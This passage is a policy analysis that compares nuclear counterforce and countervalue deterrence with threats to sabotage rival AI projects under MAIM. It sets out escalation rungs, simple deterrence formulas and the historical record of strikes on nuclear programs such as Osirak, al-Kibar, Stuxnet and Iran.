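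Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, held the opposite view. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes his warning that Americans, Soviets and Europeans could each suffer over 100 million deaths in such a war. The claim that outcomes vary could still be true, and Wohlstetter thought it would be wrong to dismiss the difference between 50 million and 120 million survivors. But the 1972 review had given little reason to think that counterforce could make the better outcomes likely.

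Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who thinks that nuclear superiority matters, cites the size of the American arsenal during the Cold War as evidence. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, he says that far fewer weapons on survivable platforms would have given the United States a second-strike capability, and argues that it built more because it believed superiority was useful. One of his reviewers, Whitlark, wants more evidence about whether leaders believed this and why. Her doubt is reasonable, since rivalry between the armed services could also have produced a large arsenal, and leaders could have been wrong about what it gained them.

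Supporters of counterforce also deny that it causes arms races. The National Institute for Public Policy, in its November 2023 *Proceedings*, points out that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. It adds that a small force aimed at cities would deter less well, so the United States would have to spend enormous sums on conventional forces instead. The timing is a fair reason not to blame the latest American program for the expansion, but it is weaker evidence about counterforce in general, because American missiles had threatened Russian and Chinese ones for decades before the expansion began.

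A counterforce threat, which is a threat to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, is destabilizing for the same reason it is believable. A president is more likely to risk nuclear war for an ally if he expects to destroy most of the enemy's weapons before they are launched. The enemy can make the same calculation, so in a crisis it has to decide whether to use its weapons before it loses them. Whether to choose counterforce therefore depends partly on the enemy. It is more useful against an ambitious enemy that might exploit a threat it didn't believe, and more dangerous against a frightened one that might attack first because it expected to lose its weapons.

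### Better accuracy and better sensors

For most of the Cold War, submarines seemed to have settled this debate, because nobody could destroy all of them at once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that technology is reopening it. Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many. But more accurate weapons make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding more difficult, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

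By their figures, a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If each shot succeeded or failed independently, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would destroy about 34 silos at the 1985 rate and about 198 at the 2017 rate. Jervis had considered the submarine missile a fairly clear sign of defensive intentions, but it has become a counterforce weapon as well.

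Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains two further effects from their longer article. Attackers used to worry that one warhead's explosion would destroy or deflect the next one aimed at the same target. This problem largely disappears when warheads stop missing, because the second is needed only if the first fails in flight. Accurate weapons can also be less powerful and can explode high enough to produce little fallout. An attack might then kill far fewer civilians, which would make it easier for a leader to order.

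Mobile missiles and submarines depend on hiding. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Such a coalition would now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could send the data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because they leave fewer targets for a growing set of conventional weapons, cyber operations and missile defenses. They also see benefits in these capabilities for the United States, which might need to disarm an enemy such as North Korea if that enemy began using nuclear weapons in a war it was losing.

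In letters to a physics newsletter in 2018, Saperstein objected that Lieber and Press had not shown any serious threat to missile submarines, and Carr and MacDonald pointed out that only the United States and Russia then kept a large share of their weapons in silos. China has since built more than 300 silos. Carr and MacDonald also objected that Lieber and Press listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding, jamming and attacks on satellites.

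Lieber and Press answered that many countries keep mobile missiles, aircraft and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons can also destroy. They also said that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This is strong evidence against the view that submarines are always safe, but it is weak evidence about modern ones, which are quieter. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, argued that a serious assessment would have to start with the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine. Better data processing can't extend that distance indefinitely, because physics limits how much a listener can learn from a faint sound. Ludvik adds that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how vulnerable today's submarines are, and that Lieber and Press's analysis of North Korean roads doesn't apply to countries as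 large as Russia or China.

The most recent scholarly assessment supports the critics. *The end of MAD* (Glaser 2025), which introduces a set of studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defenses, finds that American prospects for limiting damage are "poor and declining." Even at the 90 percent figure, an attacker using two warheads per silo would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200 silos, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. A leader would also have to trust the intelligence. In an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system said to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

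But a weaker country may take precautions without being certain that its forces are vulnerable. It might scatter its missiles, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch on warning, all of which increase the risk of an accidental war. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) warns that even non-nuclear means of paralyzing a second strike could give countries a reason to act first. However, Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming small nuclear states in several crises and have never done so, partly because they feared the conventional war that would follow.

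### Why the ABM Treaty left cities exposed

Missile defenses raise the same problem as counterforce weapons, because they work best against an enemy that has already lost most of its missiles. In the example with ten warheads per missile, each country starts with 10,000 warheads. A defense that could stop 800 warheads would let 9,200 through in a full attack, but only 100 if a first strike had left the enemy with 900. Even if a country built such a defense only to protect its people, its rival would still have to fear being attacked.

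The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles, which left their populations exposed to retaliation. Each country could defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The treaty permitted a defense of silos because protecting missiles helps a country retaliate, whereas protecting its cities helps it escape retaliation.

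The ABM Treaty did not limit the number of warheads on a missile, and both countries went on to deploy missiles that carried up to ten. Their cities remained exposed, as intended, but their silos became more tempting targets. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* argues that missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons now together weaken deterrence, and that countries respond by building more weapons, which makes new agreements harder to reach.

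### What depends on a secure second strike

Threatening cities is stabilizing only if the weapons behind the threat can survive an attack. McNamara objected to small national nuclear forces because a few exposed bombers aimed at Moscow would have made a good target in a crisis. The ABM Treaty's logic has the same limit, since an enemy's undefended cities are no help to a country whose missiles would be destroyed before launch.

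Counterforce does the most harm to stability when a country's ability to retaliate is in doubt. If both sides have submarines that nobody can find, accurate missiles may waste money and alarm the other side, but they can't disarm it. A country with only a few land-based missiles has much more to fear from the same weapons. Lieber and Press themselves expect the strongest powers to keep forces that can survive an attack, and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

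The claim that threats against cities are suicidal holds only if the enemy can retaliate. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it could threaten Soviet cities without risking its own. Once both countries could retaliate, each was safer from a nuclear attack, but neither could easily use its nuclear weapons to protect anything less important than its own survival. Making both countries' nuclear forces harder to destroy in a first strike therefore improves crisis stability but weakens threats made on behalf of allies.

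Schelling's account of reciprocal fear might also apply to a race to build powerful AI, since it requires only that acting first brings an advantage and that each side suspects the other of wanting that advantage.

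## Which threats against an AI project are counterforce and which countervalue

The nuclear categories need some adjustment to fit AI, because an AI project is not yet a weapon. A half-trained model can't do harm yet, so attacking the project is more like attacking an arms factory that hasn't delivered anything than attacking a missile in its silo. The project is also one of the most expensive things its owner has, and losing it would hurt the owner even if the project had never threatened anyone.

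Threats are easier to sort by what they do. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, considers a defender who divides its military resources between denial, which disrupts the aggressor's forces, and punishment, which damages civilian assets. For AI, a counterforce threat targets something the project needs to succeed, and a countervalue threat targets something the owner values for other reasons. A denial attack would be worth making even if the owner didn't mind the loss, because it would still stop the project. If the owner had already abandoned the project, an attack could still serve as punishment, but there would be no project left to stop.

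### The rungs of the ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange a state's possible responses to a dangerous project in an escalation ladder that runs from mild, secret measures to severe, open ones. According to MIRI, climbing the ladder slowly gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

| Rung | Effect on the project | Other harm to the owner | Category |
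|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None, unless the spies steal the model | Little | Neither, or denial of the owner's lead |
| Covert sabotage | Delays or spoils training | Little | Denial |
| Overt cyberattack on data centers | Interrupts training | Lost services, public embarrassment | Mostly denial |
| Physical attack on data centers | Destroys chips and buildings | Deaths, lost services, lost investment | Denial, with heavy punishment attached |
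| Hostilities against non-AI assets | Little or none | Whatever the attacker chooses to destroy | Punishment |

Espionage is on the ladder because a government has to find a dangerous project before threatening it. Stealing a model's weights goes further than finding the project. In a comment under *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argues that theft is a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. That is right if the danger is that one state will dominate the other, since theft removes the rival's advantage even though its project keeps running. If the danger is loss of control of the model, theft makes things worse because two governments then have it.

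Interfering with a training run is the clearest case of denial. Tampering with a model is also denial, because an owner who can't trust a model can't safely give it important work. Barnett and Scher include tampering in their version of the ladder. Delaney adds that just claiming to have tampered with a rival's model might be enough to make the rival hesitate to use it for military purposes.

More severe attacks both deny and punish. Beyond conventional missile strikes, Delaney's longer list includes nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and ends with a nuclear detonation high above the United States that would wreck electronics across much of the country. This detonation might set American AI back by years, so it would certainly deny the project. But most of what it destroyed would belong to people with no connection to AI, which makes it closer to an attack on cities.

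Peaceful pressure can also be either counterforce or countervalue. Export controls on advanced chips are a form of denial because they withhold something the project needs, while refusing to buy the rival's steel would only make the rival poorer. Delaney, though, groups sanctions, export controls and proxy wars together as measures that are not directly about AI.

### Targets with more than one use

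Whether an attack mainly denies or punishes depends on what else the target supplies and how easily the project could do without the target. A data center that trains a dangerous model may also process ordinary users' queries or run a bank's software.

Iran's attacks on commercial data centers around the Persian Gulf disrupted civilian services. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment platforms, and that an attack a month later damaged an Oracle site in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. One of its aims was to punish companies that matter to the American economy. A state might hit the same kind of building to stop a training run, but the bank's customers would face the same disruption.

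The owner also decides what to give up after an attack. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, half training a new model and half serving customers, and an attack destroys the half used for training. If the company moves the training run to the surviving chips, the project continues after a delay and customers lose their service, so an attack meant to stop the project mostly punishes its users. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

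An attack on a power plant can be denial or punishment. If the plant supplies only the project's data center, the attack is denial. If it feeds the public grid, homes and hospitals lose power too, and the better the project's backup supply, the closer the attack comes to pure punishment.

A chip factory in a third country is the hardest case. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Barnett and Scher count the destruction of chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Cutting off the supply would be denial, but it would work slowly because chips already in data centers would keep running. Losing the factory would therefore do more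 to stop the next model than the current one.

An attack on the factory would also harm a country that had crossed no red line, along with all the factory's other customers, perhaps including companies in the attacking state. Taiwan would see it as an attack on a vital industry, whatever the attacker's purpose. Because the United States already hints that it might fight for Taiwan, a Chinese attack on factories there could start a war over Taiwan as well as a dispute over AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war.

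### Preemption instead of retaliation

Even a threat aimed only at an AI project differs from nuclear deterrence in timing, because under MAIM a state acts before its rival has anything to use. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Much of it is closer to a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability, than to preemption in the usual sense of striking an enemy who is about to attack.

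Wildeford and Delaney point out that building nuclear weapons can be a red line, but only for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognize as nuclear powers. MAIM would apply a similar rule to the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and could fight back.

A nuclear attack is also much easier to recognize than a dangerous AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and usually knows who launched them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will know how advanced their rivals' AI is and will recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

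*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast with nuclear deterrence mathematically. A government considering a nuclear first strike gains *V* if the strike disarms its enemy, which happens with probability *π*. If the strike fails, the government suffers destruction *D*. The attempt costs *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds this threshold:

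*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 0.9 chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 122 to justify the strike. If the enemy hides its missiles well enough to reduce that chance to 0.1, the prize has to be worth 9,100. A secure second strike therefore makes attacking first very unattractive. According to the paper, nothing comparable restrains a state racing to build AGI. It assumes that a state that builds and keeps control of AGI will dominate everyone else, so the loser can't retaliate. It also assumes that everyone suffers if the winner loses control. The first assumption is strong. If nuclear arsenals remain safe, as Delaney expects at least at first, the loser can still retaliate and the contrast with a nuclear first strike is much weaker.

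RAND's Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM, he writes, would bring about "the institutionalization of such strikes." Mazarr concedes that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons, but says their leaders always recognized that a large nuclear attack would be futile. He would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to make their AI systems and societies resilient enough that an attack would gain little.

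Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered a similar criticism from Wildeford and Delaney. They say that MAIM never rested on retaliation and that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was a teaching aid. They also give MAIM the more modest goal of holding off destabilizing projects for some years until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify. They add that mutual assured destruction has helped prevent nuclear war for decades even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

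Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a preemptive strategy doesn't have to meet every condition for a retaliatory one. But Mazarr asks what would keep a preemptive strategy stable. If fear of retaliation doesn't restrain the United States and China, something else has to, and the two governments have barely begun to discuss the inspections and agreed limits that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

The owner of a sabotaged project still has its armed forces, so fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they suggest that China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

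Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the saboteur need not reveal itself holds for denial but not for punishment. Ruining a training run sets the project back even if nobody knows who did it. But a government that suffers an anonymous blackout has no reason to connect it with its AI project, and doesn't know whom to satisfy to prevent another.

### Why denial may turn into punishment

In 2025, Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised the more basic objection that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having its rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

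David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, expects sabotage only to delay a project, and he argues that this pushes MAIM toward punishment. He considers that a serious drawback because strategists often regard credible denial as more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment.

Part of Abecassis's evidence about delay comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small. Games also depend on what their designers and players believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about how well it would work.

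Abecassis argues that demanding inspections could also lead a state to threaten targets other than the dangerous project. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to make its rival accept inspectors. But the state needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this circularity by threatening something it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or the wider economy, until the rival let the inspectors in. Abecassis thinks such a threat would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

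### How much punishment a threat would need

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. The usual formula, as *Deterrence theory* gives it, compares the cost of the threatened response with the benefit of the forbidden act, each multiplied by its probability. The version below separates the loss of the project from any further punishment:

- *V* is what a successful project would be worth to its owner.
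- *K* is what the project costs.
- *w* is the chance that the rival carries out its threat.
- *q* is the chance that the attack then stops the project.
- *P* is the additional punishment the attack inflicts.

A state that gives up the project gets 0. A state that goes ahead spends *K*, succeeds with probability 1 − *wq*, and suffers *P* with probability *w*. On average, going ahead is worth *V*(1 − *wq*) − *K* − *wP*. The threat deters only if this is zero or less, which means:

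*w*(*qV* + *P*) ≥ *V* − *K*

Suppose *V* is 100, *K* is 10, *w* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6. The right-hand side is then 90. The chance of losing the project contributes only 48 toward it, so *P* must be at least 52.5.

If the threat included no punishment, the combined chance that the attack came and worked would have to be at least 90 percent to deter the state. With a prize of 1,000 instead of 100, it would have to be 99 percent. If sabotage were certain, the state would lose 10 by going ahead and nothing by stopping. The RAND objection is nearly right, because stopping would then save the state only the money it would have wasted.

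Harsher threats are also harder to believe. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the more severe measures on his list. If a threat is so extreme that *w* drops to 0.2, *P* has to reach 390, nearly four times the value of the prize. The required punishment grows more than sevenfold when the threat becomes a quarter as likely to be carried out, because a less credible threat also does less to deny the project.

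A government can avoid part of this problem by making separate threats. Suppose it has a 0.8 chance of sabotaging the project and only a 0.2 chance of going on to inflict the extreme punishment. The sabotage still contributes 48, so *P* needs to be 210 instead of 390. This is a reason to have several levels of escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the result would be dangerously unstable.

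The value of *w* also depends on how alarming the project looks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, to avoid a decisive disadvantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. By the time the threat became more believable, however, an attack might be less likely to work, since Mazarr and colleagues expect a state that reaches superintelligence first to be able to prevent it.

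### Fear that a rival will get there first

The calculation so far assumes that a state loses nothing more by dropping out of the race. In fact it may expect its rival to carry on and win. Let *r* be the chance that the rival gets there first if the state doesn't finish its own project, and let *L* be the loss this would cause. Finishing the project now brings the original gain and also avoids an expected loss of *rL*. The value of the prize therefore rises from *V* to *V* + *rL*, and the condition becomes:

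*w*(*q*(*V* + *rL*) + *P*) ≥ *V* + *rL* − *K*

If the state thinks its rival has an even chance of winning, and that it would lose 100 if the rival won, the prize rises from 100 to 150. The table shows how much punishment is then needed to deter the state.

| | Believable threat (*w* = 0.8) | Extreme threat (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of the rival | 52.5 | 390 |
| Even chance that the rival wins | 85 | 610 |

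This fear can affect governments that are not seeking dominance themselves. Abecassis suggests a government might let private companies keep pursuing superintelligence because it worries that any interference would ruin its chance of winning.

Evidence that the rival will also stop reduces this fear because it lowers *r*, whereas more severe threats do not reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence would slow both sides rather than speed them up. If a state were sure that its own threats would stop its rival, *r* would fall to zero and the required punishment would return to 52.5. A state whose own project is exposed while its rival's is safe gets no such reassurance, so the threats have to be mutual and both governments have to believe that they are.

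### What the replies change

The calculation only partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the cost of protecting a project. In the example, raising the project's cost from 10 to 30 reduces the necessary punishment from 52.5 to 27.5. But the extra spending also buys protection, and if it halves the chance that sabotage works, from 0.6 to 0.3, the necessary punishment rises to 57.5, slightly more than the original 52.5.

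Their proposal to threaten only especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, is a better answer to the equal-cost objection. A state that avoided those methods could keep its project, so it would lose less by obeying the threat than from sabotage. Suppose a slower and safer project would be worth 40 after its costs. With the other numbers at their original values, the punishment needed to keep the state away from the riskier project falls from 52.5 to 2.5.

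This depends on being able to distinguish the safe project from the dangerous one. Abecassis points out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a company that sets out to build a model that is better at programming may also build one that is better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would have even less information than the developers.

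Abecassis may underestimate what delay can achieve. A six-month setback means little to a state that is years ahead, but it could erase the lead of a state whose closest rival is six months behind, provided the rival keeps up its own pace. In the tabletop exercises both sides slowed down, which could leave the gap about the same.

The calculation also assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. Abecassis notes that governments are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a war might deter a government even if the average outcome favored going ahead. This makes deterrence easier than the calculation implies. He adds that fear or ambition could instead lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse.

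The two sides also disagree about whether such threats are legitimate, which affects how willing a government would be to carry them out. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid can be self-defense. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. A government that accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's argument would still have to convince its rival that it was prepared to carry out the sabotage.

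Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily than a gradual change in how a laboratory does its research, and they would have more time to respond before anyone built a dangerous system. A threat to deny the project might then be credible enough to deter with little or no added punishment. But the earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, which would make the rule harder for either government to accept.

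## What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

As far as is publicly known, no state has attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it. Several have attacked nuclear programs to stop them, and those attacks are the closest evidence about threats to a project's own assets. An attack can delay a program even when the threat of it failed to deter anyone, and a threat can deter without an attack, so delay and deterrence should be judged separately.

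### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five bombs.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq's program through new Iraqi sources, doubts that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor made Israel safer. Her *Revisiting Osirak* found that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Her 2011 policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted Osirak for experience it could use if it later acquired a more suitable reactor, free of international monitoring, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs in Osirak itself. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says that Saddam responded to the raid by committing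 to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. By the time the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program again, and Braut-Hegghammer found that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. But nobody knows how fast Iraq would have moved with the reactor intact. Iraq depended on France for reactor fuel, and France would probably have stopped supplying it if Iraq had started making plutonium illegally. The raid seems to have closed a poor route to the bomb and led Iraq to put much more effort into another. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait finally ended the program by leading to a war and then to intrusive inspections, which Israel could not have counted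 on in 1981.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which North Korea had helped to build and which had not yet started operating. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he also thought that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback." But few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and had not rebuilt the reactor when civil war broke out in 2011.

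The commentary site 19FortyFive considers the strike in Syria a success and notes that nobody found plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium elsewhere in the country. Syria's nuclear program had one important building, which Syria had needed foreign help to construct.

Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state's reaction to an attack depends on how advanced its program is, which would explain why Syria and Iraq reacted differently. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may have trouble finding another supplier. A state further along might rebuild or give up, because rebuilding costs more but the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. A state that can already produce its own nuclear material can replace its losses fastest, and it has scientists and officials with a stake in doing so, so an attack might speed up its program. Her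 example in 2011 was Iran.

### Stuxnet

Iran had already lost equipment to sabotage by then. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It was part of a covert campaign that also included killings of Iranian scientists.

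MIRI cites Stuxnet as a warning that even a successful cyberattack may destroy little, since Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a plant lost 11 percent of its machines and replaced none, a year's work would take about 13 and a half months. The actual delay could have been longer, because engineers also lost time looking for the fault, or shorter, because Iran could install new machines.

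Sabotage of this kind may damage confidence more than equipment. If engineers blame themselves for the failures, their government may conclude that the program will never work. Once the engineers suspect sabotage, they can blame every failure on it, and their discouragement fades. This complicates Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a saboteur need not reveal itself. An AI company might give up on a method after a failed training run if it suspected nothing, but it would have good reason to repeat the run if it expected interference.

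Iran accepted limits on its enrichment in 2015 after years of sanctions and in exchange for relief from them, so it is hard to say how much Stuxnet contributed.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged all of its known enrichment plants except possibly one, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency the day before the bombing began.

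*Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025), a White House press release, quotes Israel's atomic energy commission as saying that the strikes had set Iran back "by many years." The commission added that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Nobody has been able to confirm that Iran lacks such access. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, just below weapons grade. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can no longer establish how much uranium remains or where it is.

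With further enrichment, that stockpile would be enough for nine or ten weapons. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordo, with the rest probably at Natanz. Most of the stockpile is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles if the tunnels were open. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

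The bombing also made Iran's program harder to monitor. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant on June 13, 2025, the day the campaign began. Seventeen months later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had not let them return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Braut-Hegghammer had warned that attacks can drive a program underground. In December 2026, International Business Times' *Iran is Refusing to Engage in Nuclear Talks* (2026) described unusually fast construction at a fortified underground site called Behjatabad.

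*Operation Epic Fury* (2026), by the Department of Defense Inspector General, states that after the June 2025 strikes Iran also expanded its production of ballistic missiles to protect its nuclear weapons program. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, eight months after officials had said the program was set back by years. Because the new campaign was also aimed at Iran's missiles, navy and security forces, the time between the attacks does not measure how long the first strikes delayed the program. But the campaign does show how an effort to destroy a few facilities can grow into a much larger war. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By the end of June 2026, it had cost the United States an estimated $33.4 billion, and seven American service members had been killed in action and 417 wounded.

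A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June did not settle the conflict. In December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes by both sides and an American naval blockade. Officials and experts quoted by Ynet in August thought the attacks had significantly slowed the nuclear program but not eliminated it. Any estimate of the delay depends heavily on what has happened to the uranium. If Iran can recover it and has a working enrichment plant, the delay could be much shorter than the damage to its buildings suggests.

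### When governments attack

These cases are famous, so generalizing from them is risky. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, therefore assembled a dataset of every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Because the dataset includes attacks that governments considered but dropped, it can be used to study what leads a government to consider an attack, as well as what happens afterward.

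They found that the perceived threat mattered most. Governments were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. This fear was greater if the two countries had a history of violent conflict or if the country building the bomb had an authoritarian government. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

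Later work on the results of such strikes covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Only the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, and the delays they caused were fairly modest. Wartime attacks did worse, because many missed their targets or left out sites that the attacker did not know about. Fuhrmann's account includes these:

| Years | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
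| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | First raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production; saboteurs sank a shipment in 1944 |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak | Minor damage |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Unfinished Iranian power reactor at Bushehr | Varying damage over several raids |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi sites | Heavy damage to some; others escaped, partly because the attackers did not know about them |
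| 1993 | United States | Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah | Significantly curtailed one method of enrichment |

Israel's two peacetime raids, on Iraq and Syria, had advantages that later attackers could not expect, since each country had one main facility and neither was about to build a bomb. A government that attacks early faces fewer targets and a less experienced opponent, but it also has the weakest evidence that an attack is necessary.

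In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) used their findings to predict that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had many facilities, perhaps including secret ones, and enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. The first prediction looked right for 12 years, but one of the reasons for it disappeared in 2024, when Israel and Iran fired missiles directly at each other. The second has held up better, although the damage in 2025 was greater than their forecast might have implied.

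### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

The United States came close to attacking China's program before China had a bomb. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively, and his officials considered options including small nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

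A State Department study in 1964 warned that the United States might not find every Chinese nuclear site. It also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb in October.

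The Soviet Union considered attacking the nuclear facilities of China, which already had nuclear weapons, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. It is still uncertain whether the Soviet Union seriously meant to attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September and border talks began the next month, which removed much of the immediate reason for a strike. If the threat was a bluff, it may have helped bring China to the talks. But the threat did not stop the weapons program, and China tested two more nuclear devices that September.

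Other governments also considered using force but did not. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared that other countries would condemn it. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war over North Korea's program, but the United States and North Korea reached a deal that froze it for several years.

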